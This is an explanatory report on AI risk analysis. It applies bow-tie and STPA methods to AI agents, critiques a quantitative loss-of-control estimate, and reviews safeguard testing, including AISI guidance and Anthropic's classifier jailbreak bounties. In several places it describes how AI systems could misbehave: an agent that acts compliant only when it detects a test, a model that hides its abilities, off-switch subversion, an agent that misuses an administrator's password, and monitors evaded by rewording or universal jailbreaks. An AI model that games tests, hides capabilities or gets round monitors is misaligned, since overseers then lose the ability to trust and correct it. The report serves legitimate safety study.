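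The environmental pathway also has no single triggering event, because emissions from data centres build up over time. Safeguards such as efficient equipment and clean electricity exist, and operators can measure their effects. In the geopolitical pathway, a race to develop AI raises tensions until almost any event could start a war. The safeguards are diplomatic, and no AI developer could put them in place alone.

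Chin classifies gradual loss of control and geopolitical risk as non-linear and suggests conventional techniques for the other four risks. Each model covers one scenario, and none includes probabilities.

### The systems-theory objection

On 6 May 2010, leading American stock indices fell, erasing almost $1 trillion of market value, and recovered within half an hour. Investigators found that one large sell order, followed by selling from high-frequency trading programs, had caused the fall. Chin cites the crash as a precedent for gradual loss of control, because automated trading had taken years to become established. Such a crash can happen even when every trading program works as its owner intended, because each program that sells when prices fall pushes prices down further for the others.

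Nancy Leveson, who ran the 1986 programming experiment with Knight, developed the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), which covers such cases. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) explain in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that STAMP represents an organisation and its technology as a control structure. A controller, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, gives commands to keep a process within safe limits and receives feedback about the state of that process. In this model, accidents come from inadequate control and can happen even when every part works as designed.

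On the systems-theory view, a list of barriers leaves out the relationships between them. A line from a threat to a consequence cannot show a feedback loop, in which the result of one decision changes the information used to make the next. A bow-tie also needs a definite top event, which may not exist when control weakens over years. Carlucci and colleagues set bow-ties aside for both reasons, along with fault trees and event trees.

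Leveson's account of how accidents develop adds another criticism. According to Barrett and colleagues, she finds that controls often degrade as organisations grow complacent or as managers' understanding of a system becomes outdated. Weaknesses accumulate until some event exposes several of them. If investigators then guard against a repeat of that event, they leave the organisational causes in place.

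Carlucci and colleagues looked for such problems in an AI coding agent that a developer uses internally. They assumed the company already had access controls, monitoring, human code review, procedures for incidents and, for at least some agents, restricted environments.

One problem they found was a late shutdown. The command to stop an agent works, but the oversight team gives it only after the agent has produced harmful output, because the company's approval procedure takes too long or the warning sits in a queue. Some monitoring at AI companies also examines an agent's session only after it has finished, so a reviewer may approve the code before the risk score arrives.

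They used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which examines how normal variation in work can combine to cause harm, to find other problems. Over months, staff add exceptions to the permissions, remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leave the review requirements unchanged while the agent produces more code. Each decision is reasonable, but all of them respond to productivity pressure and alert fatigue, so they weaken several controls together.

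The agent's code, with any systematic bias it contains, also becomes part of the tests and documentation that reviewers use to judge its later work. Reviewers who read the agent's explanation before its code may just confirm the explanation. Ghanem gives a similar warning about seeing a machine's verdict first.

A third method, applied to the public documents, revealed gaps in authority. The documents describe controls such as a list of permitted commands, but do not specify who writes and updates the policy each one enforces. They name a role that can expand a deployment, but no equivalent role that can reduce it.

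Carlucci and colleagues have not confirmed that any of these problems occurs in practice. FRAM also does not cover an agent that deliberately works against its controls, because it assumes that people and systems are working as well as they can under imperfect conditions.

### STPA applied to a release

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is STAMP's method for finding hazards. The retailer could use it to decide whether to run its complaints agent on a new model. Barrett and colleagues designed their framework for AI systems in operation and do not intend it to settle whether more capable systems should be deployed. However, their table of causes lists "Deploy AI System" as an action that a controller can get wrong, and the same steps can organise a release decision.

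**Losses and hazards.** The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, which are leaked customer data and stolen money, and then the hazards. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system that could lead to a loss under the worst conditions, whereas in a bow-tie it is the source of harm. One hazard from Carlucci and colleagues that fits the retailer is a mismatch between the safeguards and the deployed model's abilities. Reversing it gives a rule for the system. The safeguards must always match the model's abilities, and if they stop matching, the company must detect this and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model.

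**Control structure.** Next, the analysts draw who controls what. A release manager can release a model, hold it back, restrict it or withdraw it. The agent controls refunds. Test results and the monitor's alerts go back to the manager. The drawing shows that the finance clerk's cancellations don't reach the manager, so the clerk could cancel wrong refunds every day without the manager learning that the new model was causing them.

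**Unsafe control actions.** For each command, the analysts ask how it could be unsafe. Barrett and colleagues give four types, which the retailer could fill in like this:

- *Not given when needed:* the manager leaves a model in service after the security team has shown that fraudsters can redirect it.
- *Given when unsafe:* the manager releases the new model while the monitor is still tuned to the old one.
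- *Given at the wrong time:* the manager withdraws the new model a week after the first false refunds.
- *Applied for the wrong duration:* the manager suspends the agent after a fault but puts it back before anyone has fixed the fault.

*From Silos to Systems* (2024), which applies STPA to AI, divides each description of an unsafe action into five parts: the controller, the action, how it is unsafe, the context and the resulting hazard. In the second example, the manager is the controller and the release is the action, which is unsafe because it happens at all. The context is a monitor tuned to the old model, and the hazard is the mismatch between the model and its safeguards.

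**Causal scenarios.** Finally, the analysts work out why a competent manager might do this. They check the manager's rule and beliefs, the feedback, how commands take effect, and the agent itself.

Suppose company policy allows a wider release when alerts fall during a trial. The new model words its plans differently, so the monitor detects fewer bad ones and alerts fall. The manager remembers that the monitor stopped all fifty of the red team's attacks, concludes that the new model is safer, releases it to all customers and raises the refund limit. Larger sums now depend on a monitor that detects less, even though the monitor works as programmed and the manager follows the policy.

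The agent could also cause an unsafe release by behaving well only when it detects a test. Barrett and colleagues note that an AI can lead people to make a bad deployment decision by appearing compliant while acting independently of control. They also describe controllers who know they should take a system offline but will not, because their organisation has come to depend on it. The retailer's manager might hesitate to withdraw the agent if the staff who used to answer complaints had left.

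The analysts turn these scenarios into requirements. The security team must repeat its attacks on the new model before release, the clerk's cancellations must reach the manager the same day, and nobody may treat fewer alerts as evidence of safety until a test shows that the monitor still catches planted attacks.

### Using one method to supply the other

Koessler and Schuett recommend starting with a bow-tie and using STPA to expand on complex issues, because STPA takes longer to learn and apply. Their advice suggests a reply to the systems-theory objection. Even if analysts found the pathways another way, a bow-tie can summarise those pathways and the evidence for decision-makers.

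The retailer could transfer several STPA findings to its diagram. For example, "Model replaced since the last test" would become an escalation factor on the action monitor. The retailer could control it by having the permission gateway block any model version that the red team has not tested. The head of infrastructure would own this control and could test it by trying to start the agent with an untested version.

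Part of the objection is also too strong, because bow-ties can show more than broken components. No component is broken when the retailer's agent finds and uses an administrator's password, yet this threat fits easily on the diagram. Some STPA findings could also have been reached without STPA. In an example from Touzet and colleagues, an automated policy check approves a disguised request for a laboratory protocol and the human override comes too late. A bow-tie would show this as two failed barriers on one line.

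The reply works less well for feedback loops. An analyst can list the outdated monitor, the release policy and the higher refund limit as separate escalation factors, but this would not show that each makes the next one worse. The reply does not work at all for a gradual loss of autonomy that has no identifiable top event.

STPA is better than the bow-tie at finding late commands, mistaken beliefs, missing feedback and authority that nobody has been given. For instance, the retailer's table lists an owner for the gateway, but not the person who decides whether £100 is still the right limit. The bow-tie is better at showing how much protection remains on each pathway. It shows clearly that gift-card refunds have only two barriers, and that an untested payment hold is the only barrier between the top event and the theft of money. STPA's list of unsafe control actions does not show either fact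 by itself.

Sources disagree on whether STPA finds more causes overall. Koessler and Schuett report that its inventors claim it does, but that a textbook says it may find different causes rather than additional ones. Barrett and colleagues did not compare their framework with others, and Carlucci and colleagues rejected bow-ties on theoretical grounds without drawing one for their coding agent. There is a good case for using both methods, but neither paper tested them against each other on the same AI system.

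### Coverage and gaps

Desk analysis can find gaps that other people can check. Carlucci and colleagues used the published frameworks to identify about 50 points where the described controls were incomplete or inconsistent. For example, a reader can check whether a document names the person who reports incidents. If it does not, the public record has a gap, which the developer can close by naming someone.

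It is harder to show that an analysis has found every pathway. Carlucci and colleagues say that other analysts would plausibly have drawn different control structures from the same documents. They used language models to suggest scenarios, and advise treating the results as candidates. They dropped two of their FRAM patterns, one because the safeguards they had assumed made it unrealistic and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management. Barrett and colleagues know of no technique that is guaranteed to find every pathway.

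Desk analysis also cannot show that a barrier works. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank their hazards because public documents contain no data on how often the problems occur. To find out whether a barrier works, an auditor would need internal company figures, such as the share of agent activity that the company monitors, the time from an alert to an intervention, and the number and age of permission exceptions.

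## Evidence from experts and practitioners

Where nobody has tested a barrier, an analyst can ask people who know it. The retailer has no test results for its payment hold, so its finance manager might estimate that the clerk misses between 1 in 20 and 1 in 3 false refunds, and most likely 1 in 10. If 20 false refunds a year reach the clerk, the company would lose money one to seven times a year. If the company tolerates ten losses a year, that estimate is good enough, because even the manager's worst case is acceptable. If it tolerates only three, the estimate is too wide and the company needs to test the clerk.

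The manager's range could be wrong, for instance if the manager has never watched the clerk work through a long list. Risk analysts call the systematic collection of such judgements *expert elicitation*, and much of the technique is meant to keep experts from being overconfident.

### Putting a number on loss of control

A June 2026 preprint (a paper released before peer review) estimates a median probability of 12.8 per cent that people will lose control of advanced AI by 2070, with a 90 per cent interval of 11.3 to 14.4 per cent. The estimate is based on a bow-tie diagram with six threats and six consequences, and the values for every threat and barrier come from published expert views.

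The appendix lists every input, so a reader can repeat the main calculation. The authors multiply the probability of each threat by the PFD of each preventive barrier on its path. For deceptive alignment, this gives 0.20 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.027, or 2.7 per cent.

| Threat | Probability of threat | PFD of each preventive barrier | Path total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | 0.15 | Containment 0.60; computing controls 0.40; scalable alignment techniques 0.45 | 1.62% |
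| Power-seeking | 0.18 | Red-team tests and audits 0.50; international governance 0.55; computing controls 0.40 | 1.98% |
| Deceptive alignment | 0.20 | Corrigibility training 0.60; interpretability and monitoring 0.50; scalable alignment techniques 0.45 | 2.70% |
| Loss of corrigibility (the AI no longer accepts correction) | 0.12 | Oversight protocols 0.55; interpretability and monitoring 0.50; scalable alignment techniques 0.45 | 1.49% |
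| Off-switch subversion | 0.14 | Hardware failsafe 0.65; redundant kill switches 0.60; computing controls 0.40 | 2.18% |
| Malicious misuse | 0.10 | Access control and licensing 0.45; international governance 0.55 | 2.48% |

The probabilities of the paths add up to about 12.4 per cent. The published median is slightly higher because the ranges for several threats extend further up than down. Adding the probabilities treats the threats as mutually exclusive, although a deceptive model could also disable its off switch. The assumption makes little difference, since treating the threats as independent would give 11.8 per cent.

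The barrier values matter far more, because without any barriers the six threats would add up to 89 per cent. The drop to 12 per cent depends entirely on failure rates that the authors describe as subjective. For 11 of the 17 preventive barriers, they note that they had no direct quotation for the value and inferred it. Some of the evidence they cite does not measure how often a barrier fails on demand. The figure for containment draws on informal role-playing games in which one person plays an AI and tries to talk a guard into releasing it. For scalable alignment techniques, meaning methods intended to keep working as AI becomes more capable, they rely on opinions about how hard alignment will be and how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe.

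The result is also partly circular. The authors report that their figure of 12.8 per cent agrees with expert estimates of AI risk, but they used some of the same estimates to calculate it.

### Why the interval is so narrow

The interval comes from a *Monte Carlo simulation*, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs to show how uncertainty in the inputs affects the answer. The authors gave each input a lowest, most likely and highest value, and ran the calculation 1,000 times.

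They drew each input independently. In a typical run, some inputs come out high and others low, so the errors largely cancel. Real errors might not cancel, because experts who underestimate how capable future AI will be are likely to underestimate how often it defeats containment, monitoring and kill switches alike. If all the inputs rose and fell together, the same ranges would give a 90 per cent interval of about 6 to 23 per cent.

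The paper's sensitivity test supports the same conclusion. Setting all six threats to their lowest values lowered the result to 8.2 per cent, and setting them to their highest values raised it to 17.9 per cent. Both figures are well outside the published interval, even though the barriers had not changed.

The input ranges are also suspiciously regular. All 30 barrier entries, preventive and mitigative, have a range of exactly ten percentage points either side of the most likely value, even the entry for a global emergency shutdown, for which no public protocol exists. The authors take the narrow interval as a sign of robustness, but they also note that answers to an expert survey on the same subject ranged from 10 to 80 per cent. More runs would not resolve this, because a simulation adds no information about AI beyond the authors' inputs.

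Some barriers also appear on several paths. Scalable alignment techniques and computing controls (limits on the hardware and scale available for AI) each appear on three. The total would rise from 12.4 to about 19.5 per cent if alignment techniques failed completely, and to about 21 per cent if computing controls did. The authors left computing controls out of their sensitivity test and so ranked alignment techniques as the most influential group of barriers. The same test on computing controls moves the result up or down by about 11.5 per cent of its value, compared with 10.5 per cent for alignment techniques. The omission matters because the authors recommend using sensitivity tests to help allocate resources.

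Other problems come from how they drew the diagram. It treats off-switch subversion as a threat, but bow-tie rules do not allow a failed barrier to be one. The hardware failsafe and kill switches belong on the other four paths where the danger is the AI's own behaviour. Moving them there would reduce the total to about 5.5 per cent, assuming the same failure rates and independent failures. The misuse path, which contributes a fifth of the original total, is also out of place. Someone who turns an obedient AI into a weapon still controls it, so the top event has not happened.

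Some of these corrections raise the estimate and others lower it, which is a good reason not to treat 12.8 per cent as a measurement. The authors also conclude that the risk is far above the one in a million that some American and Canadian agencies treat as negligible. This holds within their model, which gives more than 4 per cent even with every input at its lowest value. But that result depends on their judgement that each threat has at least a 5 per cent chance of arising.

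### Whether mitigation works in the model

The paper reports an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale of 1 to 10 and concludes that mitigation is effective in most scenarios. It describes the severity figure as conditional on the top event occurring, but the inputs do not support that description.

The authors multiply each consequence's severity score by the PFDs of its mitigative barriers. For human marginalisation, disempowerment or extinction, the result is 10 × 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.50 = 2.275. The six results add up to about 14, which is the expected severity once control has been lost. This total exceeds the top of the scale because the formula adds six separate scores. Multiplying 14 by the probability of the top event gives about 1.8, close to the published 1.85. The published figure therefore appears to be an average that includes cases where people never lose control, so readers can learn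 little from it about how well mitigation works after they do.

In the model, the mitigative barriers lower total severity from 52 to 14, a cut of 73 per cent. Whether they are effective "in most scenarios" depends on what happens after control is lost. If only one of the six consequences follows, and each is equally likely, the barriers stop it 73 per cent of the time. If all six begin, as adding their severities together implies, and the barriers fail independently, there is an 85 per cent chance that at least one consequence still occurs. Every consequence has a severity of 7 or more.

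The paper's optimistic conclusion therefore holds only on the first reading, and only if the barriers exist. A global shutdown that nobody has set up should have a PFD of 1, not 0.70. Even with the published values, the model implies a chance of just under 3 per cent that humanity will be marginalised, disempowered or extinct by 2070.

### A more careful way to ask

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a method that ties experts' judgements to things other people can measure. A companion paper by Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applies it to cyberattacks. The method has six steps:

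1. Analysts choose scenarios by combining a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. Their example categories allow 560 combinations, and the cyber study models nine scenarios.
2. They divide each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. They then divide the chance of success into the steps of an attack.
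3. They estimate these quantities for a world without useful AI, from historical records and case studies.
4. They choose *key risk indicators*, which are measurable signs of what an AI system can do. The cyber study uses Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-competition puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities.
5. Experts estimate each quantity again, supposing that attackers have an AI able to solve tasks up to a stated difficulty. The increase in risk is the *uplift*.
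6. A Monte Carlo simulation combines the answers.

In the IDEA protocol, each expert gives a best guess for each quantity, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a percentage for how confident they are that the true value lies within that range. The experts then discuss their reasons and answer again. The protocol is meant to reduce overconfidence. Touzet and colleagues also recommend calibration, which means checking whether events that an expert calls 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time. Murray and colleagues gave their experts simple calibration exercises, but these could not show how well anyone predicts attacks with AI systems that do not exist yet.

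The simulation runs on a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which the probability of each event can depend on the events that lead to it. For an attack with three steps, the calculation is:

P(attack succeeds) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given step 2)

The experts estimate each step for attackers who have already completed the previous one, so the calculation does not assume the steps are independent.

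In each run, the simulation also takes all its inputs from the same expert. Suppose one expert thinks each of the retailer's three barriers fails 1 time in 20, and another thinks each fails 1 time in 5. Using one expert per run gives either 0.125 or 8 successful attacks per 1,000, an average of about 4. Picking an expert at random for each barrier gives an average of only 2, because many runs then combine one expert's low estimates with the other's high ones. The preprint on loss of control does not guard against this.

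The method still leaves out some dependencies, such as how a higher chance of success might attract more attackers. Murray and colleagues also warn that it probably understates risk where rare, enormous losses make up much of the expected harm.

### Nine experts and five simulated ones

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts for the cyber study, and nine agreed to take part. The nine experts worked on one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. It had ten quantities to estimate at five levels of AI ability, so a full round required up to 50 estimates from each person. The process can take a month of part-time work.

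For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. One human expert checked the model's estimates for implausible values.

The nine experts disagreed most about quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers or the damage from an attack, and this disagreement grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. They also differed in how well they judged their own uncertainty. An expert whose answer is far from everyone else's has reason to give a wide range, but the correlation between an answer's distance from the others and the width of its range averaged only 0.38, and ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert's estimate for attackers with AI was a third of their estimate for attackers without it. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability.

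On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times as large with the human experts' figures. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the human experts did, perhaps because one model simulated all five. If the same pattern holds for the other eight scenarios, the estimates for those are too low.

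With the AI of October 2025, the models showed higher risk than the no-AI baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. Risk appeared to fall for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies, partly because of how the simulation calculates averages. It uses the formula (lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6. If the baseline damage is most likely $2 million but could be anywhere from $1 million to $20 million, the average is $4.8 million. If a simulated expert keeps the most likely value but narrows the range to between $1 million and $3 million, the average falls to $2 million. The model then shows AI making attacks less harmful only because the range is narrower.

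Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They consider the numbers more useful for comparisons, such as working out which attack steps to defend against first. The method's main advantage over the loss-of-control preprint is that some of its predictions can be checked soon, unlike a forecast for 2070. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and the next year's figures show no increase, the analysts know that something is wrong.

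Murray and colleagues also ran a small test of whether reviewers simply accept the numbers they are given. They falsified three of twelve probabilities in a baseline model, along with the reasons for them, before sending it to a cybersecurity expert. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, though the test involved only one reviewer.

The cyber study assumes that attackers have full access to the model's dangerous abilities, rather than estimating how well the AI developer's safeguards work. This amounts to giving those safeguards a PFD of 1. Murray and colleagues made this assumption because determined attackers could still get past the safeguards on leading models. They suggest adding the probability of access as a factor in future. The study also leaves out any new defences that victims might adopt.

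If testers do not bring out a model's full abilities, or the model hides them, the indicators will understate those abilities and the risk estimates for every scenario will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect this uncertainty, once included, to outweigh every other input. They believe their method could extend to loss of control, but have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. Their estimates also start from a no-AI baseline, which has no equivalent for loss of control.

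### What developers put on their own diagrams

People who build AI agents can say which safeguards exist and why others do not. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams, most often in customer support and information technology. Each developer filled in a bow-tie diagram for one risk that their team had tried to reduce, adding its causes, consequences and the controls on both sides.

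The table shows how many developers described each main type of control. The last column applies the CCPS rules for barriers, which were not part of the study.

| Control | Developers | Could it be a barrier? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflows, responses or output formats | 15 | Yes, if software enforces them |
| Checks on the agent's actions, often by another model | 14 | Yes, if a failed check stops the action, but the two models may share weaknesses |
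| Backups, monitoring, code review and testing | 14 | Backups can limit damage; the others mostly keep barriers working |
| Traces, explanations and sources shown to users | 13 | Only if the user notices an error and can stop it |
| Filters on data entering or leaving the agent | 11 | Yes, if they block or remove the data |
| Access control over data and tools | 9 | Yes, if the agent cannot override it |
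| Narrowly defined tools and reversible actions | 8 | Yes; reversing an action is mitigative |
| Human approval of actions | 7 | Yes, if the person has the time and information to refuse |

One developer's agent is not allowed to use a confidential sales database together with Google Search. This rule is close to a performance standard, because a tester can try to make the agent combine the two. Other teams relied on policies written into the agent's instructions. Eight developers worried that an agent would break such policies, and one said that such constraints are not really constraints.

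The interviews help explain why so many evidence cells are empty. Ten developers had trouble assessing risks. One, who worked on a legal and compliance agent, said there was almost no way to tell whether an answer was correct. Another could not get enough realistic test examples from the client. Seventeen worried that their controls were unreliable, often because the controls also used language models. One said that by adding such a check, "you are introducing another point of failure".

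The most common obstacle was the extra engineering work, which 22 developers mentioned. Twelve described a trade-off between control and performance, since an agent with fewer tools and less freedom is less useful to customers. Lee and colleagues see this as the central tension in the field, because developers control agents largely by removing the qualities that make them agents. In barrier analysis, limiting an agent in this way is often the right approach, since reducing a hazard comes before adding barriers. It also gives a team under commercial pressure a continuing reason to loosen its controls.

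Fifteen developers had limited ownership of risks that came from other teams' components or seemed outside their job. In one case, an agent depended on a tool with a security vulnerability, but the team that owned the tool did not prioritize the repair, so the agent's developers had to find a workaround. A diagram that named only the agent's developers as barrier owners would not have shown this problem.

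Developers also prioritized risks to their product's performance, adoption or legal compliance over wider effects such as job losses. A bow-tie drawn only by a product team may therefore leave out consequences for people who are neither customers nor users.

All 35 developers worked for one company, and Lee and colleagues chose people with experience of addressing these risks, so the group was probably more aware of them than most developers. The counts show how many developers raised a subject in an interview, and a developer who did not mention access control may still have had it in place. The study did not measure how often any control failed.

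The developers' accounts are most useful for deciding what to test. One team uses a second model to check whether the agent's explanation matches the steps it recommends. The team's developer suspects that this checker was trained on too little specialist data to be reliable. A tester could give the checker a hundred mismatched explanations and count how many it accepts.

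## Controlled tests of safeguards

If the second model rejects all one hundred mismatched explanations, the team has a measurement instead of a suspicion, but it still cannot claim that the checking model never fails. A model that wrongly accepts 1 in 50 mismatched explanations would still reject all one hundred about 13 per cent of the time.

### How many clean trials are enough

Call the barrier's failure rate p. If the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually look for the failure rate at which a clean run would be a 5 per cent fluke:

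(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a barrier passes n trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n when that rate is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The limit is therefore about 1 per cent after 300 clean trials and 0.1 per cent after 3,000. Here, 95 per cent confidence means that a barrier with a true failure rate of 1 per cent or more would pass 300 trials in a row at most 5 per cent of the time.

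By this rule, the retailer's 500 clean tests of the permission gateway support a failure rate of at most 0.6 per cent, and the action monitor's 50 clean tests support a rate of at most 6 per cent. A set of tests with one failure is still usable, but the limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n. With two failures, it rises to about 6.3/n.

The company can also use the rule to work out in advance how many planted refunds a test needs. If 20 false refunds a year reach the finance clerk and the company tolerates three losses, the clerk may miss no more than 15 per cent. Catching all of about 20 planted refunds would support a miss rate that low. The company should spread them over several months, because a clerk who finds five false refunds in one morning will check the rest of the list more carefully than usual.

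The clerk's alertness matters because the rule assumes that the trials resemble real demands. Most of the work in designing a test is making sure they do.

### AISI's five steps

In February 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, proposed a procedure for evaluating misuse safeguards in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. These safeguards are the technical measures that stop users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model.

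AISI suggests that developers base their safeguard requirements on their rules for users. For example, if a policy forbids cyberattacks, the developer would require the safeguards to prevent them, and would specify which attackers it is considering and what it assumes about them. The retailer could write, "The safeguards must stop an outsider with a customer account, £5,000 and a month to spend from obtaining refunds they are not owed." A tester would then know what counts as a failure and how much time and money to use in trying to cause one.

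**Describing the safeguards.** AISI distinguishes system safeguards, which act on people who already have access, from access safeguards, which keep attackers out. The retailer's monitor and gateway are system safeguards, while identity checks on new accounts are access safeguards. Maintenance safeguards keep the others effective over time. An example is a team that fixes vulnerabilities soon after someone reports them. In a bow-tie diagram, maintenance safeguards would be controls on escalation factors.

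To gather evidence, a developer can run a fixed set of known attacks, use AI to search for new ones automatically, or employ a red team. A fixed set is easy to repeat, but it contains only attacks people have already thought of. AISI also wants outsiders to collect some of the evidence or assess what the developer has collected.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out when a red-team result can stand in for real attacks. The requests must represent what attackers would want, and the safeguards tested must be no stronger than those in use. The red team must be more competent on average than the expected attackers, with comparable resources and good reason to succeed. In this example, the expected attackers are novices with less than $30,000. The model must also behave the same way in the test as in deployment.

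Some safeguards, such as account bans, need to be tested separately. If a developer kept banning its red team's accounts, the team would spend its time opening new ones instead of looking for weaknesses. Clymer and colleagues therefore leave the accounts open, tell team members when they would have lost one, and add time to their scores for each ban. A different team measures how long it takes to get around a ban. If it takes two hours, a tester who would have lost three accounts has six hours added to their score.

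A safeguard that is good enough at release may become inadequate as attackers develop new methods, so the developer decides in advance how often to retest it.

The developer uses the evidence and the plan to argue that the safeguards meet the requirement and will continue to meet it. AISI recommends showing this argument to outside reviewers and publishing a version with sensitive details removed.

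### Anthropic's classifier experiments

The most detailed published tests of a single kind of AI barrier are of Anthropic's *classifiers*, programs that read conversations with a model and block those in which the user seeks help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions.

Participants in a bounty programme received eight forbidden questions and were asked to find a *universal jailbreak*, a single method of getting past the safeguards that works across many requests. The largest payments ranged from $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign. Language models graded the answers against a list of key points. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as high as one from a model without safeguards. An attack that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions counted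 as a high-risk vulnerability.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Customer queries refused | Computing cost, oldest system = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
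| Internal probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final system starts with a probe, a small calculation on the internal activity of the model it guards. The probe takes almost no extra computation because the model has already produced that activity. It sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines the scores from the probe and the classifier.

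The combination also addresses shared weaknesses. On a set of about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe's scores correlated less with those of a separate classifier than the scores of two separate classifiers did with each other. Pairing the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than pairing two classifiers.

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. One participant found the only high-risk attack after 30 hours, and nobody found a method that got the system to answer all eight questions in half the detail an unguarded model gives. On the oldest system, participants had found four such methods, which took an average of 27 hours each.

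The cost and refusal figures matter because a barrier could achieve a failure rate of zero by blocking everything. The original study, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), described the design with separate input and output classifiers, which Anthropic trained on artificial examples based on a list of permitted and forbidden content. According to Cunningham and colleagues, that version refused 0.38 per cent of customer queries and added 23 per cent to computing costs, which made it hard to deploy. The 0.073 per cent in the table comes from a later implementation.

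Anthropic ran the final system's classifiers alongside real traffic for a month and found that they would have refused 1 query in 2,000. Some of those queries may have deserved refusal, so the system would mistakenly refuse at most 1 in 2,000 harmless queries.

The fall in cost is far too large to be due to chance. There is weaker evidence that the final system is harder to defeat than its predecessors. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, but they would produce one or none about 12 per cent of the time by chance. At the third system's rate, they would produce one or none nearly half the time.

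The campaigns also differed in ways that could have made the later systems look better or worse. Anthropic changed the payments and replaced four of the eight questions before testing the third and fourth systems, and the classifiers guarded three different models across the four campaigns.

A pass-or-fail count also doesn't show how useful a successful attack is. When Cunningham and colleagues tested two jailbreaks on hard science questions, the model's accuracy fell from 74 per cent to 32 per cent with one and 49 per cent with the other. An attacker who gets past the barrier may therefore get a less capable assistant. The gap between the two results worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find jailbreaks that reduce accuracy less.

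### Why attackers make the failure rate too generous

The figure of 5 in a million is not a reliable estimate of the final system's probability of failure on demand, because the 198,000 attempts were not independent trials. Someone who fails a hundred times while refining one idea learns from each failure, so the attempt that succeeds depends on the earlier ones.

The 3/n rule has the same weakness even when the trials produce no failures. Suppose the retailer's monitor misses 1 wording in 1,000. A tester who picks 300 wordings at random has a 74 per cent chance of picking none that the monitor misses, and can then correctly report a failure rate below 1 per cent. That limit applies to the average over all wordings, so it no longer holds once a fraudster finds a wording the monitor misses and sends only that, as with the story about new bank details.

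The effort needed to find a hole is often a better measure of a barrier against people who search for holes. Testers can record hours, money or both. If they stop without success after 40 hours, the result is "more than 40 hours", and a developer should not report it as "secure". If discoveries came at a steady rate, one success in 1,736 hours would support the claim that Anthropic's participants find at most about one high-risk vulnerability per 370 hours (dividing by 4.7, as before).

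AISI has measured how much effort it takes to defeat the safeguards on several developers' systems. The Decoder reports that when AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026, researchers took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert used a publicly known weakness to defeat the earlier system's safeguards against biological misuse in 10 minutes. Defeating the later system's safeguards took more than seven hours and required a new method.

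That is about forty times the effort, but AISI had still found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. It also found that the improvement was uneven:

- In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about this work, an AISI researcher said that recent models from some providers might take 30 minutes to defeat and others five hours.
- The same model can be well defended against biological misuse and weak elsewhere, because developers build some monitors for only one subject.
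- Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, fall quickly. Users can remove the training that makes the model refuse and switch off any separate filter.

In a public competition, more capable models were not reliably harder to attack, and capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness across models. AISI attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to how much work developers put into them.

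Effort is also an imperfect measure, because others may be able to copy the first attacker's method without repeating the work. AISI's 10-minute result shows how little time an attack takes once somebody has published the weakness. Automation can also reduce the time people spend on an attack. In February 2026 AISI announced a technique that generates universal jailbreaks automatically, even against the best-defended systems.

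The retailer can compare effort with reward. Suppose a skilled fraudster needs 40 hours to find a complaint that defeats every barrier, each success pays £100, and the retailer notices and closes the loophole after five successes. Many people will not do a week of skilled work for £500. If the retailer takes a year to notice, the same barriers will deter hardly anyone. Clymer and colleagues build this comparison into a model of uplift, using curves that relate the time spent on evasion to the number of requests fulfilled.

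### Tests of the hazard and tests of the barrier

Testers often switch safeguards off. AISI notes that developers usually deploy advanced models with filters that block dangerous behaviour, so leaving the filters on would hide the abilities it wants to measure. A test without safeguards measures the hazard and how often a barrier would be needed, but not whether the barrier works.

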